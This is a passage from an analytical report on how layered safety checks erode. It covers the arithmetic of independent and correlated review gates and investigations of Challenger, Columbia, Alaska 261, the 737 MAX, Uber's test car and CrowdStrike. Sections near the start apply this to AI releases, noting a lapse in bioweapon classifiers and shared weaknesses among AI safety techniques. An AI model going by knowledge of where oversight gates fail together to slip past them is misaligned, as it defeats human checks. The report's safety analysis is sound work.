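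Surgeons have a similar problem when they report a new procedure with no deaths. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) points out that after n cases without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This approximation works for n above 30. For 20 releases, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 14%, so the clean record alone cannot establish a lower failure rate. Showing that the rate was below one in 250 would take roughly 750 clean releases.

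The argument depends on severe faults being rare. If half of all releases contained one, 20 clean releases would be 7.6 times as likely with three gates as with one. Engineers can therefore learn from experience whether their reviews catch common bugs, but they learn much less about rare, severe faults. The calculation also assumes that people notice every escaped fault and that new releases resemble old ones. Neither assumption is safe in AI. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for almost a year without their bioweapon classifiers before the company fixed the gap, and each new model may be able to do things that earlier ones could not.

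A company can get into this position without removing a gate. If each gate's catch rate slips from 80% to 75%, faults escape once in 3,200 releases instead of once in 6,250. The team running each gate would see a decline of only five percentage points, but the company's overall risk would nearly double because the gates' miss rates multiply.

Planted faults are much more informative. If a company inserted 20 known faults and its reviewers caught them all, that result would be about 74 times as likely with three gates as with one.

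### Faults that every gate misses

The example assumes that the gates fail independently. Suppose instead that 10% of severe faults are invisible to all three gates, while each gate still catches 80% of faults overall. Each gate must then catch eight-ninths of the visible faults. All three miss about one in 730 visible faults, but they miss every invisible one. A severe fault now escapes once in 494 releases, almost 13 times as often as before.

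| Gates in place | Faults escape if the gates are independent | Faults escape with the shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Once in 6,250 releases | Once in 494 releases |
| 2 | Once in 1,250 releases | Once in 450 releases |
| 1 | Once in 250 releases | Once in 250 releases |

Adding more gates with this blind spot could not reduce escapes below once in 500 releases. Removing the third gate does little harm, and a company might be right to replace it with a weaker check that looks for different things. A clean record does little to reveal the blind spot, since twenty releases without incident are only 1.04 times as likely with independent gates as with gates that share it. Planted faults won't reveal it either if the people who choose them overlook the same things as the reviewers.

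*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance stays at 10%. The paper checks seven safety techniques against seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concludes that many of the weaknesses are shared. The analysis is theoretical and covers mostly methods for training and designing models, so it does not measure how much the weaknesses of review gates overlap. Shared weaknesses are also a concern when AI reviews AI-written work.

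One weakness on their list is a low willingness or ability to make the sacrifices safety requires, which connects this arithmetic to the race models. A deadline can weaken every gate at once, even when the gates are designed to catch different faults. Suppose the company in the example rushes one release in ten, and each gate catches only half the faults in a rushed release. Faults then escape about once in 2,500 releases, and nearly two-thirds of those escapes come from the rushed releases.

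### A level that nobody chose

In some race models, decision-makers control safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, lets each country choose a safety policy between 0 and 1, where 1 is a moratorium. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, however, firms control only their speed. Safety improves at a steady rate whatever they do, so it can never erode.

Armstrong and colleagues come closer to describing erosion with their "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions slightly, then slightly more, as its rivals do the same. But in their model every cut is a deliberate response to a rival, and the teams always know how safe they are. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may not know this, and that a company may "defect without intending to" if it fails to foresee the results of spending little on safety. They say a fuller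 model should treat this more realistically. Rasmussen's account of work drifting towards a boundary nobody can see includes this possibility, but it does not calculate how rivals would respond to one another.

The omission affects which remedies would work. Suppose a developer weighs its rivals, its customers and the risk of disaster, and settles on three gates that let a fault through once in 6,250 releases. If every gate then slips by five percentage points, the developer is running about twice the risk it chose, and its managers may sincerely go on quoting the old figure. A fine or an agreement with rivals could persuade the developer to choose a safer level, but it would still need to measure its gates to find out whether it had reached that level. Measurement could also help show whether managers had chosen a lower level of safety or their gates had eroded, since the result would surprise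 them only if the gates had eroded.

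## Accident investigations: inspections reduced one step at a time

Organisations seldom publish the memos showing how they weakened a safety check. After a fatal accident, investigators can collect those memos, question the people who signed them and examine the broken parts. Their reports on two space shuttles and an airliner include enough names and dates to trace how a check was weakened over time.

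### Challenger: a limit that moved with the damage

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

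Engineers had doubts before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. The opening could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Thiokol did not expect significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He wrote two more memos, which a superior signed and sent up the management chain in January 1978 and January 1979. The Commission found no reply to either.

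The table shows what happened next. "Readiness review" here means the series of meetings, from the contractor up to NASA headquarters, that each launch had to pass.

| Date | What changed | Who approved it | Evidence offered | Left unexamined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1980 | NASA lists the joint as having a backup seal | NASA, after a certification review | Pressure tests and test firings | Whether the second ring would seal once the joint had opened |
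| March 1982 | The third flight goes ahead after the second came back with a ring burned 0.053 inches deep | Nobody, since the damage never reached the top-level review | None | The damage itself |
| March 1983 | NASA accepts that the joint has no reliable backup, and waives the rule requiring one | Michael Weeks, at headquarters | The 1980 certification review | Whether the joint needed a new design |
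| March 1984 | Some burning becomes acceptable | Top-level readiness review | A calculated maximum depth and a laboratory test | The cause, on which Thiokol's full answer took until August 1985 |
| February 1985 | Gas getting past a first ring becomes acceptable | Top-level readiness review | A one-page chart citing "limited exposure and redundancy" | Cold, which Thiokol had raised at a lower-level review |
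| July 1985 | Marshall places a formal constraint on launches, then waives it for every flight | Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager | A leak check at higher pressure | The damage calculation for the other joints |

The 1984 decision replaced a standard of no damage with a numerical limit on damage. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn a ring to a depth of at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. Marshall concluded in its problem log that the burning was "not a constraint to future launches".

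In April 1985 an O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint burned to a depth of 0.171 inches and never sealed. Thiokol's latest prediction for that joint had been 0.070 inches. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the joints between booster segments was also suspect. Mulloy replied that a bad ring had gone undetected because the leak check was done at low pressure, and that checking at higher pressure would prevent this.

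The leak check was probably making the damage worse. Technicians forced air into the joint to confirm that the rings sealed. Putty could hide a leak at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure. The stronger blast also blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings at ignition. As the pressure at the nozzle joint went from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. NASA changed other things in those years, including the brand of putty, so pressure may not explain the whole rise. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol testified that they had known about the holes. They had accepted the holes because they wanted to be sure each joint passed its test.

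Managers higher up heard little of this. Until March 1983, Marshall had to report all problems and trends in flight-critical hardware to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston. A revision that month dropped safety problems and trends from the requirement. The Presidential Commission found that the proposal had come from Houston's director of safety, who later explained it as an attempt to streamline the system now that the shuttle was "operational". None of Marshall's monthly problem reports from 1984 and 1985 went to the programme's managers. Over the same period, Marshall's safety staff shrank while the number of flights grew.

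By December 1985 Marshall wanted long-standing problems off its list, and Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close the O-ring problem, although a task force was still looking for a fix. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 Marshall's log recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy called that entry an error, but it left the review of Challenger's flight with no open constraint to discuss.

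### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast for the next morning was well below freezing. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected to inventing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching. Challenger lifted off with the rings at about 31°F.

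Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued for delay, told the Presidential Commission that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. In a normal readiness review, the contractor had to show that it was ready to fly. Lund gave a similar account, saying, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

Others remembered the evening differently. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before earlier flights, and Jerry Mason, Thiokol's most senior manager in the room, said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him. Mulloy also had some evidence from two tests at 30°F, in which a ring had sealed in time, although in a test device and not in a real joint.

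The managers had looked only at flights with damage, whose launch temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Data on the undamaged flights was also available, and including it shows that damage was more common in cold launches. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged a joint between segments, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. NASA had raised the leak-check pressure on those joints, but that does not explain the difference. Among the 15 flights after the increase, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones. Marshall's director of quality, Wiley Bunn, said afterwards that the data "just jumps off the page at you" once someone assembles it properly, but nobody had done this count before the launch.

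All three kinds of weakness described at the start of this report were present. Burned rings came to be accepted through a series of small decisions, none of which was meant to allow 0.171 inches of erosion. Problem reporting was cut by an open, signed decision. There was also a gap in the launch criteria, which had never covered the temperature of the joints.

It is less clear whether money and schedule caused the disaster. In 1973 NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, but NASA chose it mainly because it was cheapest. The evidence on later decisions is mixed. Two shuttle managers told the Commission that the 1983 waiver was approved so that the next flight could leave on time, but Weeks, who signed it, denied this. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan instead saw normalisation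 of deviance by people who were following the rules.

A decision made the day before the disaster favours Vaughan's reading. On 27 January, much the same group of managers called off the launch because of crosswinds, so they were willing to accept a delay for a hazard their procedures covered. Pressure could still have influenced them, since a manager can defend a delay more easily with a written limit than with an engineer's worry.

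### Columbia: fewer inspections and almost no rejections

After Challenger, NASA created a headquarters office for safety, reliability and quality assurance, under its own associate administrator. The shuttle's budget and workforce then fell by 40% during the 1990s, as the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported from the investigation into the loss of Columbia in 2003. SpaceRef's *Understanding Columbia and Fixing NASA* quotes the investigators' finding that the government's discretionary spending grew by more than 25% in purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, so the shuttle cuts were not part of a general reduction in spending. NASA also handed the shuttle's daily operations to a contractor, United Space Alliance.

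The contract changed what NASA's inspectors did. A government mandatory inspection point is a step at which the contractor's technicians must stop until a government inspector has examined the work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives these figures:

| Where | Kind of inspection | Before | After | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kennedy Space Center | Government | Not given | Not given | More than 80% |
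| Marshall | Government | 49,000 (1990) | 13,700 (2002) | 72% |
| Marshall | Contractor | 821,000 (1990) | 461,000 (2002) | 44% |

NASA based the smaller inspection programme on past risk analyses and seldom revisited them. It did not require regular reviews of the list of required inspections, and staff rarely changed the list except after an obvious failure. The Board found that the list omitted numerous critical items and included inspections that served no purpose, so part of the problem was which inspections remained. Two years before Columbia's last flight, staff at Kennedy began asking for a final inspection of the main engines. Managers repeatedly refused because they had too few inspectors, and substituted an informal review.

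Board member Duane Deal described a reversed burden of proof here too. He said in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Columbia investigator says report didn’t go far enough* that inspectors had to justify mandatory checks on certain critical parts, when managers should have had to justify leaving them out.

In the remaining inspections at Kennedy, inspectors had 141,127 opportunities to reject work between October 2000 and March 2003 and recorded 20 rejections, or 0.014%. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this rate statistically improbable, and technicians and inspectors agreed. Quality managers had discouraged rejections and told inspectors to settle problems with the contractor on the spot, which left no record. Witnesses said people played inspectors against each other until one accepted work that another had refused. A manager had also cancelled the systems that reported each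 fix back to the person who found the fault.

After the accident, 445 engineers and quality staff reread about 16,500 work documents from two of Columbia's missions and its last major overhaul. Each document should already have passed at least three layers of oversight, but the reviewers found 310 instances of paperwork with work steps still open. None of these contributed to the accident.

The Columbia accident happened because a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The missing inspections at Kennedy did not cause the accident either. The Board described the weaknesses in quality assurance as "unrelated to the Columbia accident", though serious enough to contribute to a future one.

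NASA decided openly to hand over operations, but in the Board's account, the inspections that followed seem to have been reduced through a series of small decisions. There were similar cutbacks at most NASA centres, with no sign that anyone assessed their combined effect. Another board member, Stephen Turcotte, told Warwick that inspection points change as aircraft get older and that the shuttle programme had not kept up.

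Board member John Logsdon said budget cuts had left NASA "operating too close to too many margins", but also that NASA gave up so much oversight because it wrongly regarded the shuttle as a mature system. Managers who believed that might have cut inspections even with plenty of money. Turcotte said the shuttle programme "should not be deciding its own margins", and the Board wanted a safety organisation independent of it. Later reviewers of NASA's reforms warned, in a report carried by SpaceRef, about requirements that start as mandatory and become "goals" when they prove difficult.

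### Alaska Airlines 261: a longer interval at each revision

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots had lost control of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail that keeps the nose level. A motor tilts the stabiliser by turning a long steel screw, the jackscrew, inside a nut made of softer metal. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in its 2002 report that the nut's threads had worn away and failed because the airline had not greased the screw and nut enough.

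To protect the nut, mechanics greased the screw and, less often, measured how loosely it fitted to see how far the threads had worn. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing every 300 to 350 flight hours. In 1985 Alaska Airlines was already waiting twice that long, and over the next eleven years it lengthened the intervals for both tasks with the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

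| Year | Greasing interval | Wear-check interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 700 flight hours | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1987 | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 1988 | 1,000 hours | 26 months (about 6,400 hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 hours | 26 months |
| 1994 | 1,600 hours | 26 months |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 hours) | 30 months (about 9,550 hours) |

The steps together multiplied the greasing interval by 3.6, though none multiplied it by more than about 1.6. Some steps were not specifically about the jackscrew. From 1988 mechanics greased it at every eighth "A check", a routine package of maintenance tasks. When the airline moved A checks from every 125 flight hours to every 150, and later to every 200, the greasing interval grew too. In 1996 the airline switched to a calendar limit with no cap on flight hours, so a busier timetable could increase the flight hours between greasings without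 anyone changing a document.

For the last extension of the greasing interval, the FAA relied on the manufacturer, which had by then raised its recommended interval to 3,600 hours. Nobody tested how a nut would wear under the new greasing and wear-check intervals combined, even though each task was the backup for the other. One missed greasing leaves the screw without fresh grease for 5,100 hours at a 2,550-hour interval, compared with 1,400 hours at a 700-hour interval, and the next wear check is also further away. The NTSB later asked the FAA to look for other critical tasks whose intervals had grown without adequate engineering justification.

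The accident aircraft had its last wear check in September 1997. Mechanics first measured the looseness at 0.040 inches, the most the rules allowed, and planned to replace the assembly. A later shift measured again, got 0.033, and returned the aircraft to service. It flew almost 8,900 more hours without another check. Under the 1985 schedule, another check would have been due nearly 4,000 hours before the crash. The NTSB found that the measuring procedure was unreliable, so that check might not have caught the wear.

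Of the three accidents, this is the clearest example of small decisions adding up to a result that nobody chose. The original design also had no fail-safe mechanism to prevent disaster if the threads gave way. There is less evidence about motive. Longer intervals save an airline money, but the NTSB's statement of probable cause covers the greasing, the extended intervals, the FAA's approvals and the missing fail-safe, and does not mention cost or schedule. It lists the longer greasing interval as a contributing factor. The main cause was greasing that the airline's mechanics missed or did badly, which could have happened on any schedule.

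### What accident reports can establish

These reports are strongest at establishing the order of events. Columbia's investigators examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted over 200 formal interviews, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*. Many of the most useful documents, like those Vaughan used, were written before the accident. Investigators can also check what people remember against physical evidence such as burned rings and stripped threads. When witnesses disagree, as Weeks and his colleagues did over the 1983 waiver, a good report includes both accounts.

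Statements about what would have happened otherwise deserve less trust. Challenger's launch director testified that he would have stopped the countdown if he had known about the engineers' 53°F limit. That may well be true, but he testified after seven people had died, when any other answer would have been hard to give.

The hindsight objection applies here too, since these reports cannot show how often the same changes do no harm. NASA's rules required a waiver for every shuttle component that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the vehicle, so waivers were routine. The Commission traced the waiver that preceded a disaster but did not compare it with the others, so a manager cannot use its account to decide which waiver to refuse. Alaska Airlines greased its jackscrews more often than the manufacturer's latest recommendation required, so an auditor comparing the two figures in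 1999 could have considered the airline cautious.

Barkett and colleagues point out that organisations that have not failed withhold the records needed for a comparison. The cuts to shuttle inspections come closest to providing such evidence, because the Board found them while investigating a loss with a different cause. They show that a large organisation can remove most of its government inspections, and come to record almost no rejections, without the cuts causing an accident. But the Board found them only because a shuttle had been lost, and it could not compare NASA with a similar organisation that had kept its inspections.

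## Accident investigations: self-certification and missing software checks

NASA and Alaska Airlines reduced checks that already existed. Four later failures, two at Boeing, one at Uber and one at the security company CrowdStrike, also involved other weaknesses. Sometimes the company under review did the checking, and sometimes no check covered the work that went wrong. Software was central to three of the four, which makes those three more relevant to AI development than the failures of NASA's booster joint and Alaska Airlines' jackscrew.

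### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The most detailed account of how the aircraft passed its safety review is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That objection carries less weight against the report's strongest evidence, which is emails, minutes and survey results from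 inside Boeing.

The FAA has to certify every new American airliner design. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in the industry do part of the work, as regulators in other countries do. It used to appoint these people individually, and each dealt directly with an FAA contact. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, which lets it authorise a whole company to choose and manage the employees who act for the FAA.

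Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these "authorised representatives", who judged whether its designs met the FAA's rules. The FAA delegated this review but still wrote the rules, whereas frontier AI developers write their own safety frameworks and also judge whether they have met them. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including only 24 engineers, six of whom were senior.

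Representatives' questions went through Boeing managers and advisers before reaching the FAA, partly because the FAA wanted its experts to receive fewer questions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which the FAA commissioned from American and foreign aviation authorities, concluded that these layers prevented "free communication" of concerns.

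The FAA meant to delegate the review of low-risk, well-understood designs and to review anything new or critical to safety itself. But the share of 737 MAX certification tasks it delegated to Boeing rose from 32% (28 of 87) in 2013 to 87% (79 of 91) by November 2016, four months before the aircraft was approved.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version of one and let Boeing approve it from then on. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version.

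Heavy delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, across more than 10 million flights a year. That record is far stronger evidence of safety than a clean record over 20 AI releases would be. But many of those flights used designs that the FAA had certified years earlier, so the record is a poor guide to how well the FAA was reviewing new ones.

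### MCAS gains power without a new assessment

The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the part of the tail that also failed on Alaska Airlines flight 261. To decide when to act, MCAS used a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. People at Boeing came across several of its dangers years before the crashes:

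- In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In June 2013, staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. If they stressed that it was new, the minutes warned, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.
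- In December 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.
- In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. About three hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign.
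- In June 2016, one of Boeing's certification staff asked what would happen if the sensor data was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. In both crashes, it kept running.

After the redesign gave the MCAS software more power, Boeing did not re-evaluate it or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. An AI developer would leave the same gap if it changed a model after testing it and released the new version without repeating the tests.

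At least four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the simulator result, but they had no specific duty to report it, and the House committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, said he had not known about the result, or that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. He had relied on his engineers' advice, which is an example of one of Hollnagel's shortcuts, "has been checked by someone else".

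The certification produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The review made that judgement with hindsight, so the questions Boeing's own staff asked in 2015 and 2016 are better evidence that a reviewer could have found the fault in time.

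The FAA openly chose its new delegation system in 2005. It then gradually transferred certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, without ever making a single decision that Boeing should certify almost the whole aircraft. When a system on the aircraft was redesigned, Boeing treated its analysis of the earlier version as sufficient, which left a gap in the safety review.

### Pressure on staff, and the replies

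Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They answered two years before the first crash, so hindsight could not have influenced their answers. Teal and the MAX's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, both knew about the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

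The FAA surveyed its aviation safety staff after both crashes, and only 25% of the 7,147 staff replied. Of those, 49% believed nobody would address safety concerns, and 43% thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately, including 54% of those in the aircraft certification service. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight. But 71% said their immediate manager supported safety, and 69% felt comfortable reporting problems. Dissatisfied staff may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages could overstate discontent across the agency.

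Boeing developed the 737 MAX under direct commercial pressure. It had been considering a new aircraft when its rival, Airbus, launched a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. In 2011 American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from repeat testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money.

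Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines also promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to retrain in a simulator. The discount could have totaled nearly $400 million if Southwest had exercised all its options. An entry in Boeing's tracking database opened the 2013 discussion of MCAS with "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". This record is the most relevant to safety review because it connects cost to how staff planned to present the software to regulators, whereas a countdown clock shows only that people were in a hurry.

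Boeing replied to the House committee in September 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS. It said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about the system by name and described it as "new". Boeing also pointed out that no rule had required it to share the document with the simulator result. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, but objected to how Boeing presented it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments, which made its importance hard to recognise.

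Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX certification had complied with the regulations. Government auditors largely agreed. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that they found the company and the agency had followed established processes, but that the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to an existing aircraft was inadequate. The audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The FAA said it had "already made substantial progress" on reform, according to Aviación al Día's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021). The auditors were not sure the FAA could yet identify the next high-risk problem at Boeing.

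Criticism came from both parties. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran those tests while recertifying the aircraft after the crashes.

Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks". The 2013 plan to play down MCAS looks calculated, but the later emails are more ambiguous. When an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety", but noted that a pilot could end up fighting the system. Some people at Boeing seem to have known that a closer review would be expensive without believing that the aircraft was dangerous. The House committee found it "difficult to know" whether Boeing's failure to share what it knew was intentional deception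 or poor judgement.

### A door plug that nobody recorded opening

On 5 January 2024, minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 left Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of the aircraft. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some versions of the aircraft use as an exit. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug before delivery to repair faulty rivets, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout* reports that any one of the four bolts would have kept the plug on the aircraft.

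Boeing's rules required a record whenever workers removed a part, so that someone would check that they reinstalled it properly. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* found that workers had opened the plug without creating this record, and that Boeing had no documentation of who did the work. The missing bolts went unnoticed because inspectors who rely on records to know what to check had no record of this work.

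The NTSB found that the probable cause of the door plug blowout was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that the FAA had not dealt effectively with known problems in Boeing's record-keeping and handling of parts, according to Airport Industry-News' *Boeing oversight failures cited in Alaska Airlines 737 door plug blowout*. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that "an accident like this only happens when there are multiple system failures" (OPB, 2025). Homendy credited Boeing's new chief executive with many improvements but wanted more. Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems have been redesigning the plug so that it stays in place even if the bolts are missing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

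Five years before the accident, Boeing was planning to replace some of its quality inspections with process controls, which are tools and working methods that make mistakes less likely or automatically record whether a mechanic has completed a step. A wrench that measures every bolt it tightens may be more reliable than a tired inspector checking many identical fittings. But process controls protect only the work that people put through the process, and whoever opened the door plug bypassed it.

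The evidence doesn't show that the inspection plan caused the accident, although the two are similar. To establish a link, investigators would have to show that Boeing had dropped an inspection that would have covered the reinstalled plug. The probable cause instead concerns the parts-removal process. More inspectors might not have helped, because without a removal record they would have had no prompt to look at the plug.

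The role of production pressure is also uncertain. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Renton, warned the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was damaging quality there. Pierson later told the House committee that he had said the military would have stopped work, and that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization". His testimony is evidence of pressure at the same factory, but from five years before workers opened this plug. Saying that the workers skipped the record because they were in a hurry would be a guess.

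### Uber's test car: several protections removed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the car as a modified Volvo with one operator. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph as it approached her.

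Uber put two people in each test car until late 2017, when it switched to one. The second person's main job was to log how the software behaved, so Uber could see the change as removing a clerical role. But a second person might also have noticed that the driver was watching a video.

Uber had also limited emergency braking. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which in the NTSB's view "removed a layer of safety redundancy" because Uber had not fully replaced them. Unnecessary hard braking can cause a crash, so Uber had a reason to limit it. But to avoid false alarms, its own software waited a second before reacting to an emergency, and a car at 45 mph travels 66 feet in that time. The software would then brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually.

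Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* (2019) reports that the sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software repeatedly changed its classification of her. The operator looked down 23 times in the three minutes before impact. According to a second Transport Topics report (2019), the final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five. The operator was therefore looking away for nearly all the time in which the car could have avoided Herzberg.

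Rasmussen's account of layered defences fits this case. Uber ran a car with weaker automatic braking, which can seem acceptable if an alert person is ready to brake. It also relied on one person, which can seem acceptable if the car will handle emergencies. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, so nobody was responsible for working out how much protection remained. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

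The NTSB found that Uber had an inadequate safety culture, but its findings do not establish that Uber removed the second operator to save money or keep up with a rival. Cost or competition may have encouraged Uber's choices, since a second operator meant paying a second salary and several companies were trying to develop self-driving cars. The NTSB also noted that Uber's self-driving division had made improvements since the crash.

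### CrowdStrike: a fast update with no first stage

On 19 July 2024, an update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company's main product, a program called a sensor, runs deep inside the operating system to watch for attacks, so a fault in it can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company updated the sensor in two ways.

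New versions of the sensor contained code, so CrowdStrike put them through stress testing, fault injection and Microsoft's certification programme, and released them in stages. The second kind of update, Rapid Response Content, told an existing sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike classed this as configuration data and designed it to deal with new threats "at operational speed". An automated program called the Content Validator checked each update, which then went out without a staged release. This lighter process had a benefit, because customers remain exposed to a new attack until they receive an update.

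The fault had been present since February. A new sensor feature expected 21 pieces of information, but the code supplied only 20. This caused no trouble while the rule for item 21 was a "wildcard", which accepts any value, because the sensor then never read that item. One of the updates on 19 July contained a rule that checked item 21 for a specific value. To apply it, the sensor read beyond the end of its data, which crashed the computer.

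In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) gave three reasons it had thought the update was safe: the testing done before the feature's first use, trust in the validator, and the success of earlier updates. None could have revealed this fault. The 12 automated test cases and the four earlier updates all used a wildcard for item 21, so they would have succeeded whether or not the fault existed. The validator assumed that the sensor would receive all 21 items. As with the gates in the earlier probability example, the checks seemed independent but missed the same fault.

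CrowdStrike made several changes:

- It corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check that number before reading them.
- It added tests that use a specific rule for every item, and began testing every new update individually.
- It now sends updates to a small group first, then to successively larger ones, and can withdraw an update if problems appear.
- It lets customers choose when and where to install these updates.
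- It hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code, and they began with the code and process behind the July failure.

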